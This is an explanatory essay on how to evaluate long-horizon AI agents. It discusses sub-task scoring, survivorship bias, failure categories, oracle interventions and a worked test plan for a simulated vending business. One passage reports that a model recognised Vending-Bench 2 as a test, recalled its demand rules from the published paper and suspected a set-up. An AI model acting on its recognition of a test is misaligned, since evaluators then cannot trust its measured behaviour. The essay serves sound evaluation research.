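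An average score also doesn't show how often an agent finishes the whole task. Suppose one agent always completes the same three of the trip's four sub-tasks and never the fourth, while another completes all four on 75% of runs and none on the rest. Both average 0.75, but the first never finishes a trip. Also, in many of the benchmark's tasks, most of the points come from hidden tests that run the agent's program on harder inputs, so a score of 0.6 may mean that the program handles only some inputs rather than that the agent completed 60% of the work.

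Li and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is finishing long tasks, not carrying out individual steps correctly. Their main evidence is that 79% of unresolved runs timed out, but this can also happen because a model is slow. They also didn't test the sub-tasks alone, and they say that a single one typically takes many minutes to hours, so the sub-tasks were not easy.

The benchmark's second version gives some idea of how much speed matters. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 77 tasks, with a three-hour limit per task. The best, GPT-6-astra, passed 37. The time per step ranged from 23 seconds for MiniMax M3 to 141 seconds for Hunyuan hy4. Hy4's successful runs took a median of only 58 steps but a median of 121 minutes, so at least half of them would have timed out under the old 90-minute limit.

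Some agents stop early instead. In the first version, agents voluntarily ended 14 runs with a score of at least 0.75 but below the pass mark, which Li and colleagues attribute to agents not checking their work well enough. Seven models stopped on the same legal task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87. The models could share a weakness, or the grading program could be checking something the instructions don't make clear, as may have happened in *APIFlow-Bench*.

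The second version also grades the work every 30 minutes, which can reveal that an agent has overwritten something it had already got right. Suppose the hotel booking is correct after 60 minutes but wrong after 90, because the agent changed the dates while writing its message to the traveller. A single grade at the end would show only that the hotel booking was wrong, but the two checkpoints would show that a later sub-task had damaged an earlier one. The evaluator has to save each sub-task's score at every checkpoint, because the total can stay the same while one part improves and another gets worse.

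On 30 tasks in which agents had to reproduce a program's behaviour from examples, runs averaged 0.221 with pass-or-fail scoring and 0.653 with partial credit. The gap suggests that unfinished work has some value, although the size of the gap depends on how many points the designers gave to the early stages.

### Sub-tasks that only some runs reach

An agent that fails early never attempts the later sub-tasks, and a grading program that inspects only the final state gives it no credit for them. *ColorBench* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead tracks which sub-tasks an agent completes in each of 175 smartphone tasks, such as finding a paper in one app and sending it to a contact in another. The researchers linked 1,989 screenshots by the actions that lead from one to the next, so an agent can take different routes and go back after a mistake. Milestones along these routes mark completed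 sub-tasks of 15 types, including searching, sharing and paying.

For each type, they calculate an "atomic capability" score, the number of milestones the agent reached divided by the number of sub-tasks of that type it attempted. Sub-tasks the agent never attempted because it failed earlier don't count. The score for a late sub-task therefore comes only from runs that got past the earlier ones, and those runs may come mostly from easy instances.

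Suppose an agent has to book flights and then a hotel for each of 100 easy trips and 100 hard ones. It books flights correctly for 90% of the easy trips and 20% of the hard ones. When it starts from correct flights, it books the hotel correctly for 90% of the easy trips and 30% of the hard ones.

| | Easy trips | Hard trips | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Correct flights | 90 | 20 | 110 |
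| Correct flights and correct hotel | 81 | 6 | 87 |
| Hotel success if every trip starts with correct flights | 90% | 30% | 60% |

The agent reaches the hotel step on 110 trips and succeeds on 87 of them, so its hotel score by ColorBench's method is 79%. If the evaluator gave it correct flights for every trip, its hotel score would be 60%. ColorBench's method scores it too high because 90 of the 110 trips that reach the hotel step are easy. Counting the hotel step as failed on trips that never reach it gives 44%, which is too low.

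This can also make an improvement look like a decline. If a new version of the agent books flights correctly for 90% of both kinds of trip and is just as good with hotels as before, it reaches the hotel booking on 180 trips and succeeds on 108 of them. Its hotel score falls from 79% to 60%, although it now completes 54% of all trips instead of 44%.

Scores from surviving runs also can't be used to detect interactions. Their product always equals the success rate for the whole trip, so the independence prediction would match that rate however badly the sub-tasks interfered with each other.

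ColorBench's results include odd rankings of this kind. OS-Atlas-Pro-7B scored 100% on navigation sub-tasks but completed only 6.9% of whole tasks, while Qwen3-VL-235B scored 0% on navigation but completed 30.9% of whole tasks. Survivorship and small samples may partly explain this. Many scores for the rarer sub-task types are simple fractions such as one-sixth or three-quarters, which suggests the agents attempted them only a few times.

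Low sub-task scores need to be interpreted as cautiously as high ones. Song and colleagues warn that high scores don't directly reflect capability, but they consider low scores good evidence of why an agent fails. For example, they conclude from GLM-4.5V's score of zero on saving that it can't save. But if the model made only six attempts, it would have a 26% chance of failing all of them even with a true success rate of 20%. It might also have reached the wrong screen because of an earlier mistake. Evaluators should publish the number of attempts behind each score and start important late sub-tasks from a correct state on every instance.

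### Reading failed runs

A record of the agent's actions can show what went wrong before a sub-task failed. In one ColorBench task, the agent had to find a paper on a social media app, send it to a contact, then look it up on arXiv, download it and send the file. Some models stopped after sharing the post. Others reached arXiv but got stuck in a loop because they hadn't kept the paper's title from the first app. From the sub-task scores alone, this second failure might look like an inability to search arXiv.

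Wang and colleagues tried to make such readings systematic for their HORIZON benchmark. They reviewed earlier studies of agent failures, borrowed ideas from a method that engineers use to analyse how products and processes fail, and arrived at seven categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | The agent doesn't notice that a command was refused |
| Instruction | The agent overlooks an exception such as "except my files" |
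| False assumption | The agent uses a database column that doesn't exist |
| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before the data transfer is complete |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent ignores a rule that is still in its context |
| History error accumulation | The agent builds on an early result that was wrong |
| Memory limitation | The agent loses information that no longer fits in its context |

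A run can belong to several categories, since one mistake often leads to another. In one run, the agent was counting customer reviews, saw "126 records found" on a report about products, and gave 126 as the number of reviews. Wang and colleagues present this as a false assumption, but someone else might call it a failure to read the page properly.

Two experts independently labelled 40 failed runs, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.61. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

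*κ* = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would produce 20% agreement, a kappa of 0.61 means that the experts agreed about 69% of the time. Wang and colleagues then had a language model label runs, which makes it practical to label thousands of them. The model's agreement with one human annotator on 40 failures was 0.84. This is higher than the agreement between the two experts, but it mostly shows that the model can reproduce one person's judgments, not that those judgments identify the true causes. With 40 runs and seven categories, some categories also probably had very few examples.

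Wang and colleagues report that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, and they recommend improving planning and memory instead of relying only on stronger models. Part of this shift follows from how the failure categories are defined. In a three-step run, an agent can't lose information from a full context or build on a long chain of earlier errors, so those labels will be more common in long runs whether or not these failures are why more runs fail.

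The diagnosis also depends on the choice of categories. *TRACE* (2026) divides failures into only three groups: actions and plans, monitoring, and evaluation of the outcome. HORIZON classifies the agent's failure to notice a refused command as an environment failure, but *TRACE* would probably classify it as a monitoring failure. A developer might respond to the first label by making the environment more stable and to the second by making the agent check the results of its commands.

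### When two sub-tasks conflict

Labels are least informative when a failure comes from how two sub-tasks interact. When the Lisbon trip went €70 over budget, one reader could blame the €520 flights, because €410 flights were available. Another could blame the €450 hotel, because a €380 room would also have solved the problem. A third could call it a planning error, because the agent never divided the budget.

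Blaming the first mistake doesn't settle which booking caused the failure, because the €520 flights were not a mistake when the agent bought them if a cheap enough hotel was available. Blaming the sub-task where the failure became visible would select the hotel only because the agent booked it second. The same two bookings in the opposite order would have counted as a flight failure.

The failed trip would have succeeded with either cheaper flights or a cheaper hotel, so both bookings are causes of the failure. If an evaluator makes annotators choose one, the resulting shares of blame will add up to 100% but depend on the rule for choosing. It is better to record both bookings and the budget constraint that connects them.

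The evaluator can then check that explanation by returning to the state before the suspected mistake, changing one booking and letting the agent continue. The booking has to change in the environment itself, because rewriting only the agent's history can hide an error that still needs fixing. The evaluator also needs to run several continuations, since the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt without any change.

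### Replacing parts with perfect substitutes

An oracle intervention extends this check to many runs. The evaluator replaces a sub-task or skill with a perfect substitute, called an oracle, and measures how much more often the agent completes the whole task. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) used three games in which a computer can work out the best move at any point. It mainly tested Qwen3 models with thinking mode turned off. These models have 4 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

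In ListWorld, the agent has to turn one list into a shorter one by removing elements by position, from left to right. Suppose the list is 4, 7, 2, 9, 5 and the target is 4, 2, 5. Counting from zero, the 7 is in position 1 and the 9 is in position 3. After the agent removes the 7, the 9 moves to position 2. If the agent still removes position 3, it deletes the 5 and can no longer reach the target. In TreeWorld, the agent searches a branching structure for a particular value, and in GridWorld, it crosses a grid while avoiding holes.

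Rakhsha and colleagues gave the agents three kinds of help:

- Planning: before each move, the oracle describes a small sub-task that lies on an optimal path and needs no further planning. In ListWorld, this could be to remove the 9.
- State tracking: the oracle states the current situation, such as the list as it now stands.
- History pruning: the oracle deletes the earlier turns, leaving the task and the current state.

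Without help, success dropped sharply as the games got longer, even though the agents chose a best move on most turns. In some settings, they chose a best move more than 60% of the time but almost never completed the game. Accumulated errors could explain this, since an agent with a 60% chance of getting each step right would complete ten required steps only 0.6% of the time.

Which kind of help worked best depended on the game. History pruning helped most in ListWorld, which suggests that old versions of the list distracted the agents. State tracking helped most in TreeWorld, where the agent has to remember which branches it hasn't explored. In GridWorld, planning helped, state tracking made little difference and pruning made performance worse. Planning helped Gemma 3 models only minimally in ListWorld, perhaps because it is obvious which elements to remove and the hard part is finding their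 positions. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes planning as consistently useful.

The effects of pruning and state tracking also depended on the model. To compare sizes fairly, the researchers gave larger models longer games, so that all models started from a success rate of about 30% in ListWorld and TreeWorld and about 75% in GridWorld. Pruning helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but hurt those with 14 and 32 billion, while larger models tended to gain more from state tracking. The longer games don't easily explain the harm from pruning, because a longer history should contain more distractions to remove. Since the cause of failure is specific to the model and the task, an evaluator has to repeat the test for each new agent.

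The oracles gave advice as text, which the models could misread or ignore. The models also did worse when the examples in their prompt didn't match the format of the advice. A small gain from an oracle may therefore mean either that the skill wasn't the problem or that the models didn't use the advice.

A large gain can be ambiguous too. The planning oracle follows the best route through the whole game, so it supplies coordination as well as a correct next move. The Lisbon flight booking raises the same issue. An oracle for the flight sub-task alone would pick the €520 flights, which do nothing for the budget, while an oracle for the whole trip would pick the €410 flights. An evaluator could run both substitutions, and any extra benefit from the €410 flights would measure how much choosing flights without considering the hotel hurts the result.

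### Why every combination is necessary

Replacing one sub-task at a time can miss an interaction completely. In the invented success rates below, three agents each complete 49% of trips without help and 100% when the evaluator supplies both bookings.

| Reason for the failures | No replacement | Flights only | Hotel only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate mistakes in each booking | 49% | 70% | 70% | 100% |
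| Bookings that together exceed the budget | 49% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| The same wrong date in both bookings | 49% | 49% | 49% | 100% |

When the mistakes are separate, each replacement multiplies the success rate by about 1.43, and the two together multiply it by about 2.04, as expected if the sub-tasks are independent. In the budget case, either replacement solves nearly every problem, so an evaluator who tested only the flights or only the hotel would blame whichever one they tested.

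The wrong date is the most misleading case. The agent misreads the traveller's request and books everything a week late. Correcting only the flights or only the hotel leaves the other in the wrong week, so neither correction has any effect on its own. An evaluator who tested only these single replacements would conclude that neither booking mattered.

One common way to summarise such an experiment is to average the gain from replacing the flights across two cases, one where the agent books its own hotel and one where the hotel is already correct. That average is 25.5 points for all three agents, so it can't distinguish them. Rakhsha and colleagues chart their combinations separately, but they compare games and model sizes using averages of this kind, which can hide an interaction between two kinds of help.

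The experiment could include only six combinations instead of eight, because pruning removes the agent's history, and the agent can't continue without it unless it is given the current state. Planning was either on or off, and in each case the agent received no other help, state tracking alone, or state tracking with pruning. The experiment therefore tested pruning only alongside perfect state tracking, and it does not estimate what pruning would do for an agent that had to keep its own record.

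Testing every combination takes four conditions for two sub-tasks, 16 for four and 1,024 for ten. With ten sub-tasks, an evaluator could instead test each one alone and every pair, which takes 56 conditions including the run without replacements. The evaluator can reduce this further by using failed runs to identify pairs that seem to share a budget, a date or a file. However, testing only single sub-tasks and pairs could miss an interaction that appears only when three or more sub-tasks are involved.

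Song and colleagues ran a related experiment with imperfect substitutes. They added modules for planning, reflection and memory to two models and counted how many of 175 tasks each completed. Qwen2.5-VL-32B completed 30 tasks without modules, 42 with planning and 44 with reflection. With both, it would have completed 56 if the gains added and about 62 if they multiplied, but it completed only 46. GUI-OWL-32B completed 50 tasks without modules, 49 with planning and 55 with reflection. With both, it completed 54, which equals the sum of the separate changes.

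Song and colleagues suggest that weaker modules can hold back stronger ones. The Qwen result is consistent with that, but it could also occur if two modules fix many of the same failures. The shortfall is only ten tasks, so chance could account for much of it. They also left out two of the eight combinations, memory with planning and memory with reflection, so their results can't show how memory interacts with planning alone or with reflection alone.

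### Evidence from better harnesses

Developers often infer the cause of failures from a change that reduces them. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides a long task among three roles, normally played by the same model. A manager chooses the next sub-task and writes a contract for it, with a goal, limits and success criteria. An executor carries out the contract in a fresh context. An auditor, which can inspect the environment but not change it, then checks the result. The manager updates a saved record of the task using only what the auditor has verified, and the harness discards the executor's history.

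Qwen 3.7-Plus scored 77.2% with this harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, compared with 69.7% with Claude Code. On WeaveBench, whose tasks combine graphical programs with the command line, it scored 80.7% with this harness and 51.8% with Claude Code. The new harness also used Claude Code to run its executor. The gains are good evidence that the original setup limited the model's performance.

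They are much weaker evidence about which limit mattered, because several things changed at once. The fresh context removes old text, which would help if length were the problem. The saved record passes results between sub-tasks, which would help if the agent were losing information it needed later. The contract makes the manager divide up the work explicitly. The auditor gives the agent another chance when a sub-task fails, which would raise the score even if the sub-tasks were independent and the agent were just unreliable at each one.

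Ma and colleagues attribute the difficulty of long tasks to accumulating errors, crowded contexts and loss of the task's state, and a gain of 7.5 points on Terminal-Bench could come from reducing any of these. An evaluator could tell these explanations apart by adding the features in different combinations while keeping the model and the token budget constant. As in *LUMINA*, some combinations wouldn't work, because an executor with a fresh context needs a saved record to continue from. That leaves three setups: no saved record, a saved record with the old context, and a saved record with a fresh context. Testing each with and without the auditor makes six versions.

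## A worked test plan for a simulated-business benchmark

An evaluator can save a simulated business at any point and restart an agent from there, so it is practical to combine several of these methods in one plan. A vending machine is a natural choice because the dispute began with one, but the business simulations now in use are more complicated.

### Business simulations now in use

Andon Labs has replaced its original Vending-Bench with *Vending-Bench 2*, which lasts a simulated year. *Vending-Bench 2* describes the ability under test as staying coherent and managing the business successfully. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) also sets out to measure long-term coherence. Its agents run a startup for a year, choosing contracts and assigning eight employees to them. About a third of the clients secretly add work after the agent accepts a contract.

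*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has agents run a software company for 500 days to test planning, information gathering, adaptation and coordination together. In *AutoVend*, one agent runs 20 vending machines from a shared warehouse for 180 days to test whether it can coordinate sites, plan restocking visits and learn from experience.

| Benchmark | Starting cash | Best model | Second-best model | Scores for parts of the work |
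|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | $500 | Gemini 4 Carbon, $16,484 | GPT-6 Astra, $15,515 | None |
| YC-Bench | $200,000 | Claude Opus 4.6, $1.27 million | GLM-5, $1.21 million | Causes of failed contracts |
| CEO-Bench | $1 million | Claude Fable 5, $12.6 million | GPT-5.6 Sol, $11.3 million | Advertising choices, cash forecasts, planning |
| AutoVend | 40,000 yuan | GPT-6.1 Sol, 309,350 yuan | GLM-5.3-Flash, 148,430 yuan | Product range, waste, pricing, stock on shelves |

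The Vending-Bench 2 figures come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from mid-November. The YC-Bench results date from April 2026, so they don't include the newest models. CEO-Bench ranks each model by the best of its three runs, while the other figures are averages.

Models have plenty of room to improve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in Vending-Bench 2. A simple program with fixed rules made $15.8 million in CEO-Bench, more than any model, and another such program beat four of the five models in AutoVend. However, the CEO-Bench comparison favors the program, because the researchers chose its settings by trying many combinations in the simulator.

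### Harder parts as well as a longer whole

In the original Vending-Bench, ordering mostly meant sending a valid email. In Vending-Bench 2, suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or change the terms after attracting a buyer. Deliveries can be late, suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. These changes make the simulation more realistic but also make the sub-tasks harder, so a low score is weaker evidence than before that an agent struggles with the length of the task.

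Andon Labs observes that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at getting low prices. The steady tool use is evidence of endurance, but getting low prices would also raise the score of a two-week business. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, with $9,628. According to 新智元, it placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods. It also had memory problems, and a single bank balance can't show how much each weakness cost.

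Sub-task scores from full runs are useful, but they depend on the situation each agent has created. In *AutoVend*, GPT-6.1 Sol earned the most but also lost the most to poor pricing, at 30 yuan per machine per day compared with 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The calculation takes each agent's stock as given, and Sonnet's machines were completely empty on a quarter of days, which limited how much it could lose through bad prices. To compare their pricing, an evaluator would have to give both agents the same stock.

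Even an obvious lapse in coherence may not be caused by the length of the run. In one YC-Bench run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a rule on turn 7 to do one task at a time, then accepted four tasks on turn 8. The harness keeps the last 20 turns, so the rule was still in the model's context.

### Saved starting states for five sub-tasks

This plan is illustrative, and its success rates and token counts are assumptions. It uses a single vending machine with $500 in starting cash, a $2 daily fee and deliveries that take a few days. The evaluator creates 100 instances with different products, demand and wholesalers, and saves a starting state for every sub-task in each instance.

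| Sub-task | Saved starting state | The agent passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Stock is low, nothing is on its way, and two wholesalers' price lists are available | It places a valid order that covers the next week and leaves enough cash for the daily fee |
| Tracking deliveries | An order is due today, but the storage is still empty | The goods are in the machine by the end of the next day, without a duplicate order |
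| Restocking | The goods are in storage and the machine is nearly empty | The right products are in the machine by the evening |
| Pricing | The machine is full, two weeks of sales records are available, and three prices are far too high | The new prices earn at least 95% of the best possible profit over the next week |
| Collecting cash | The machine holds $150 and the bank account holds $3 | It collects the money before a fee goes unpaid |

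An agent that does nothing fails all five tests. Tracking deliveries is a separate sub-task because the original Vending-Bench agents often failed between ordering and restocking.

Half of the saved states should come from a simple rule-based program and half from the agents' own runs, because states from the program alone might be tidier than anything the agents normally encounter. The evaluator should give every agent the same set of states.

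Chen and colleagues use separate random-number generators for different parts of their simulation, so that an agent's actions in one area don't change chance events in another. In the vending business, this would prevent an extra email to a wholesaler from changing next week's weather. They also warn that a supplier played by a language model may reward promises that an agent couldn't realistically keep, so the wholesalers in this plan follow fixed rules.

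The evaluator should also change the company's name and the rules that determine demand. According to 新智元, Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 as a test, recalled from the paper how demand for each product worked, and suspected a set-up when a supplier closed. A model that treats an empty storeroom as a possible set-up could fail the delivery test even if it understands how deliveries work.

The evaluator can use the separate scores to predict how often a full run should succeed. Suppose a 120-day business needs 16 orders, 16 deliveries, 16 restockings, 16 cash collections and 4 price changes, or 68 sub-tasks in all. An agent that completes each kind 99% of the time should complete all 68 without an error in about 50% of runs (0.99^68).

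### Clear and ambiguous notices, fresh and long histories

The delivery test has four versions, which combine two kinds of notice with two kinds of history. The ambiguous notice is an email from the wholesaler that gives only the date, and the goods arrive that afternoon. The clear notice says that the goods will arrive by 3 p.m. and that a second email will confirm this. The fresh history contains only the instructions, the current state and a page of notes, while the long history adds 30,000 tokens of earlier business records. The version with the ambiguous notice and fresh history also serves as the separate test of tracking deliveries.

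The earlier records should include no deliveries. If they showed ten orders arriving in the afternoon, the agent could work out the timing from them, so a long history would make the task easier. The records should also be free of mistakes, because a model can make more errors after seeing its own. The evaluator can produce such records by starting the business with a full storeroom and letting the rule-based program run it for a few weeks.

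| | Fresh history | Long history |
|---|---|---|
| Clear notice | 98% | 96% |
| Ambiguous notice | 80% | 55% |

In these invented results, the long history barely matters when the notice is clear. If the two changes acted independently, the agent would pass about 78% of runs with both (0.80 × 0.96 / 0.98). It passes only 55%, so a long history makes an ambiguous notice much harder to handle.

But even with the 80% success rate in the fresh condition, most long runs would fail, because an agent would complete 16 deliveries without a failure only 3% of the time.

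Testing only two lengths of history, such as 20 and 50 turns, could miss a better one in between. In tests by He and colleagues, four models kept their last 20, 30, 40 or 50 turns. Three made the most money with 30 turns, and GPT-5.4 did best with 20. Each setting had only three runs per model, so the results are rough, but they suggest that either too little or too much history can hurt.

The harness also determines what counts as a long history. CEO-Bench's harness clears the record of past actions every simulated week and keeps only the instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit. An agent on day 400 therefore has no long transcript, though its notes may be out of date. To give the agent a long history in that harness, the evaluator would have to lengthen the memory file.

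### A checkpoint with the same right answer

To test whether a longer assignment changes how an agent starts, the evaluator runs two versions that are identical except that the agent is told the business will last 30 days in one and 120 days in the other. The evaluator scores both versions on day 14 and applies the paired test.

Cash on day 14 would be a bad score for comparing the 30-day and 120-day versions. Suppose a wholesaler sells a $150 membership that saves the agent $3 a day. Over 30 days the agent would save $90 and lose $60 overall, so it should refuse. Over 120 days it would save $360 and gain $210 overall, so it should join on the first day. By day 14, an agent that joined would have saved only $42, leaving it with $108 less than an agent that correctly refused in the 30-day version. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that the longer run had made the agent perform worse.

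Other decisions have the same problem. A large order at a discount may make sense only if there are months left to sell it. Testing different prices costs money at first, but the information is worth more if the business runs longer. An agent near the end of its 30 days should let its stock run down, because only money in the bank counts in Vending-Bench 2.

The plan therefore leaves out memberships and bulk discounts, limits storage to a week's stock, and tells the agent the best prices. On day 14, the evaluator checks whether the machine contains the right products, every delivery reached it on time, and the agent paid every fee and placed no duplicate orders. To confirm that the same actions are right at both run lengths, the evaluator can search for the best strategy for each length and drop any instance where the two strategies differ before day 14.

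CEO-Bench also has a short version, but it tests something different. Chen and colleagues cut the simulation to 50 days, told agents to maximise cash over that period, and found that no model finished above its starting balance. They concluded that models are also weak at coordinating decisions towards a short-term goal. This is some evidence that agents struggle even without a 500-day horizon. But the company starts with no customers and has to spend money to attract them, so the conclusion depends on how much a good strategy could earn in 50 days. Comparing the results with day 50 of the long version would not help, because an agent with 450 days left should invest more.

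Another of their experiments suggests that difficulty matters a great deal even when length stays the same. Removing the competitor made the simulation much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### What the plan would cost

Running every instance to the end would be very expensive. Running 100 instances 8 times at each of 2 lengths takes 1,600 runs. At 25 million tokens per run, as in the original Vending-Bench, that would use 40 billion tokens. Andon Labs says a run of the new version outputs 60 to 100 million tokens, which would bring the total to between 96 and 160 billion.

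Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a simulated year costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, 1,600 runs would cost about $166,000 with Sol or $1.3 million with Astra.

Saved states and short segments mean the plan needs much less compute. Most sub-tasks need perhaps 25 model calls, which might use 100,000 tokens in total with a fresh history. If the history is long, the harness resends 30,000 extra tokens at every call, and the total rises to around 800,000. The evaluator can also stop both versions of the business at the day-14 checkpoint, since nothing after it affects the score. The evaluator must hide this early stop from the agent, which would otherwise plan for a 14-day business.

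| Test | Runs | Tokens per run | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sub-tasks alone (all except tracking) | 3,200 | 0.1 million | 0.32 billion |
| Delivery test, fresh history | 1,600 | 0.1 million | 0.16 billion |
| Delivery test, long history | 1,600 | 0.8 million | 1.28 billion |
| Both lengths, up to day 14 | 1,600 | 2 million | 3.2 billion |
| Full 120-day runs | 100 | 25 million | 2.5 billion |
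| Total | 8,100 | | 7.46 billion |

This is less than a fifth of 40 billion. The 100 full runs are still necessary, because only they can show whether the whole business succeeds as often as the separate scores predict. Each run uses a different instance with ambiguous notices throughout, and passes only if the agent completes all 68 sub-tasks without an error. At a predicted success rate of 50%, the margin of error on 100 runs is about 10 percentage points either way, so the plan would miss a small interaction effect.

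### What five runs miss

A failure that occurs in 20% of runs has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of being absent from all five runs of a model. With three runs, as in the other three benchmarks, the chance of missing it is 51%. An evaluator needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Seeing it in one of five runs gives only a rough estimate of how common it is, since that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%.

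Reporting the best run makes such failures even harder to see. If a failure ruins 20% of runs, it will ruin all three of a model's runs less than 1% of the time, so the best run will almost always look fine. GPT-5.6 Sol came second in CEO-Bench with a best run of $11.3 million, although its other two runs went bankrupt around day 190.

The number of simulated worlds matters as much as the number of runs. CEO-Bench and AutoVend repeat each model's runs in one world with the same random seed. If an agent always fails in 20% of worlds and never in the rest, repeated runs in one world will usually miss the failure, however many the evaluator makes. Testing the agent in 100 worlds would show the failure in about 20.

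### Which claim each result would support

The test plan should specify before testing how large a difference counts as a decline. Several patterns can occur at once, so more than one row of the table may apply. Where a row points to a particular sub-task, an oracle intervention in the full runs can show how much that sub-task contributes to the overall failures.

| Result | What it supports | Claim the authors could make |
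|---|---|---|
| The agent often fails ordering, restocking, pricing or cash collection alone | That sub-task is too hard for the agent | The benchmark measures this skill as well as sustained work |
| Every separate score is high, and full runs succeed as often as predicted | Small errors accumulate | The agent isn't reliable enough for this many sub-tasks, but it shows no sign of declining |
| Ambiguous notices cause failures equally often with fresh and long histories | Unclear timing is the obstacle | The benchmark measures coordination, and a short version would do so too |
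| A long history causes failures equally often with clear and ambiguous notices | The long history itself does harm | The agent does the same work worse after a long history, in this harness |
| Failures are common only with an ambiguous notice and a long history | History makes uncertainty harder to handle | The agent copes less well with unclear events as its history grows |
| The day-14 score is lower when the business will last 120 days | The longer assignment changes early behaviour | Assigning a longer job makes its beginning harder, which is different from the agent declining over time |
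| The agent does well on every short test, but full runs succeed less often than predicted | Something the short tests leave out causes failures | Running the whole business adds difficulty, but the cause is still unknown |
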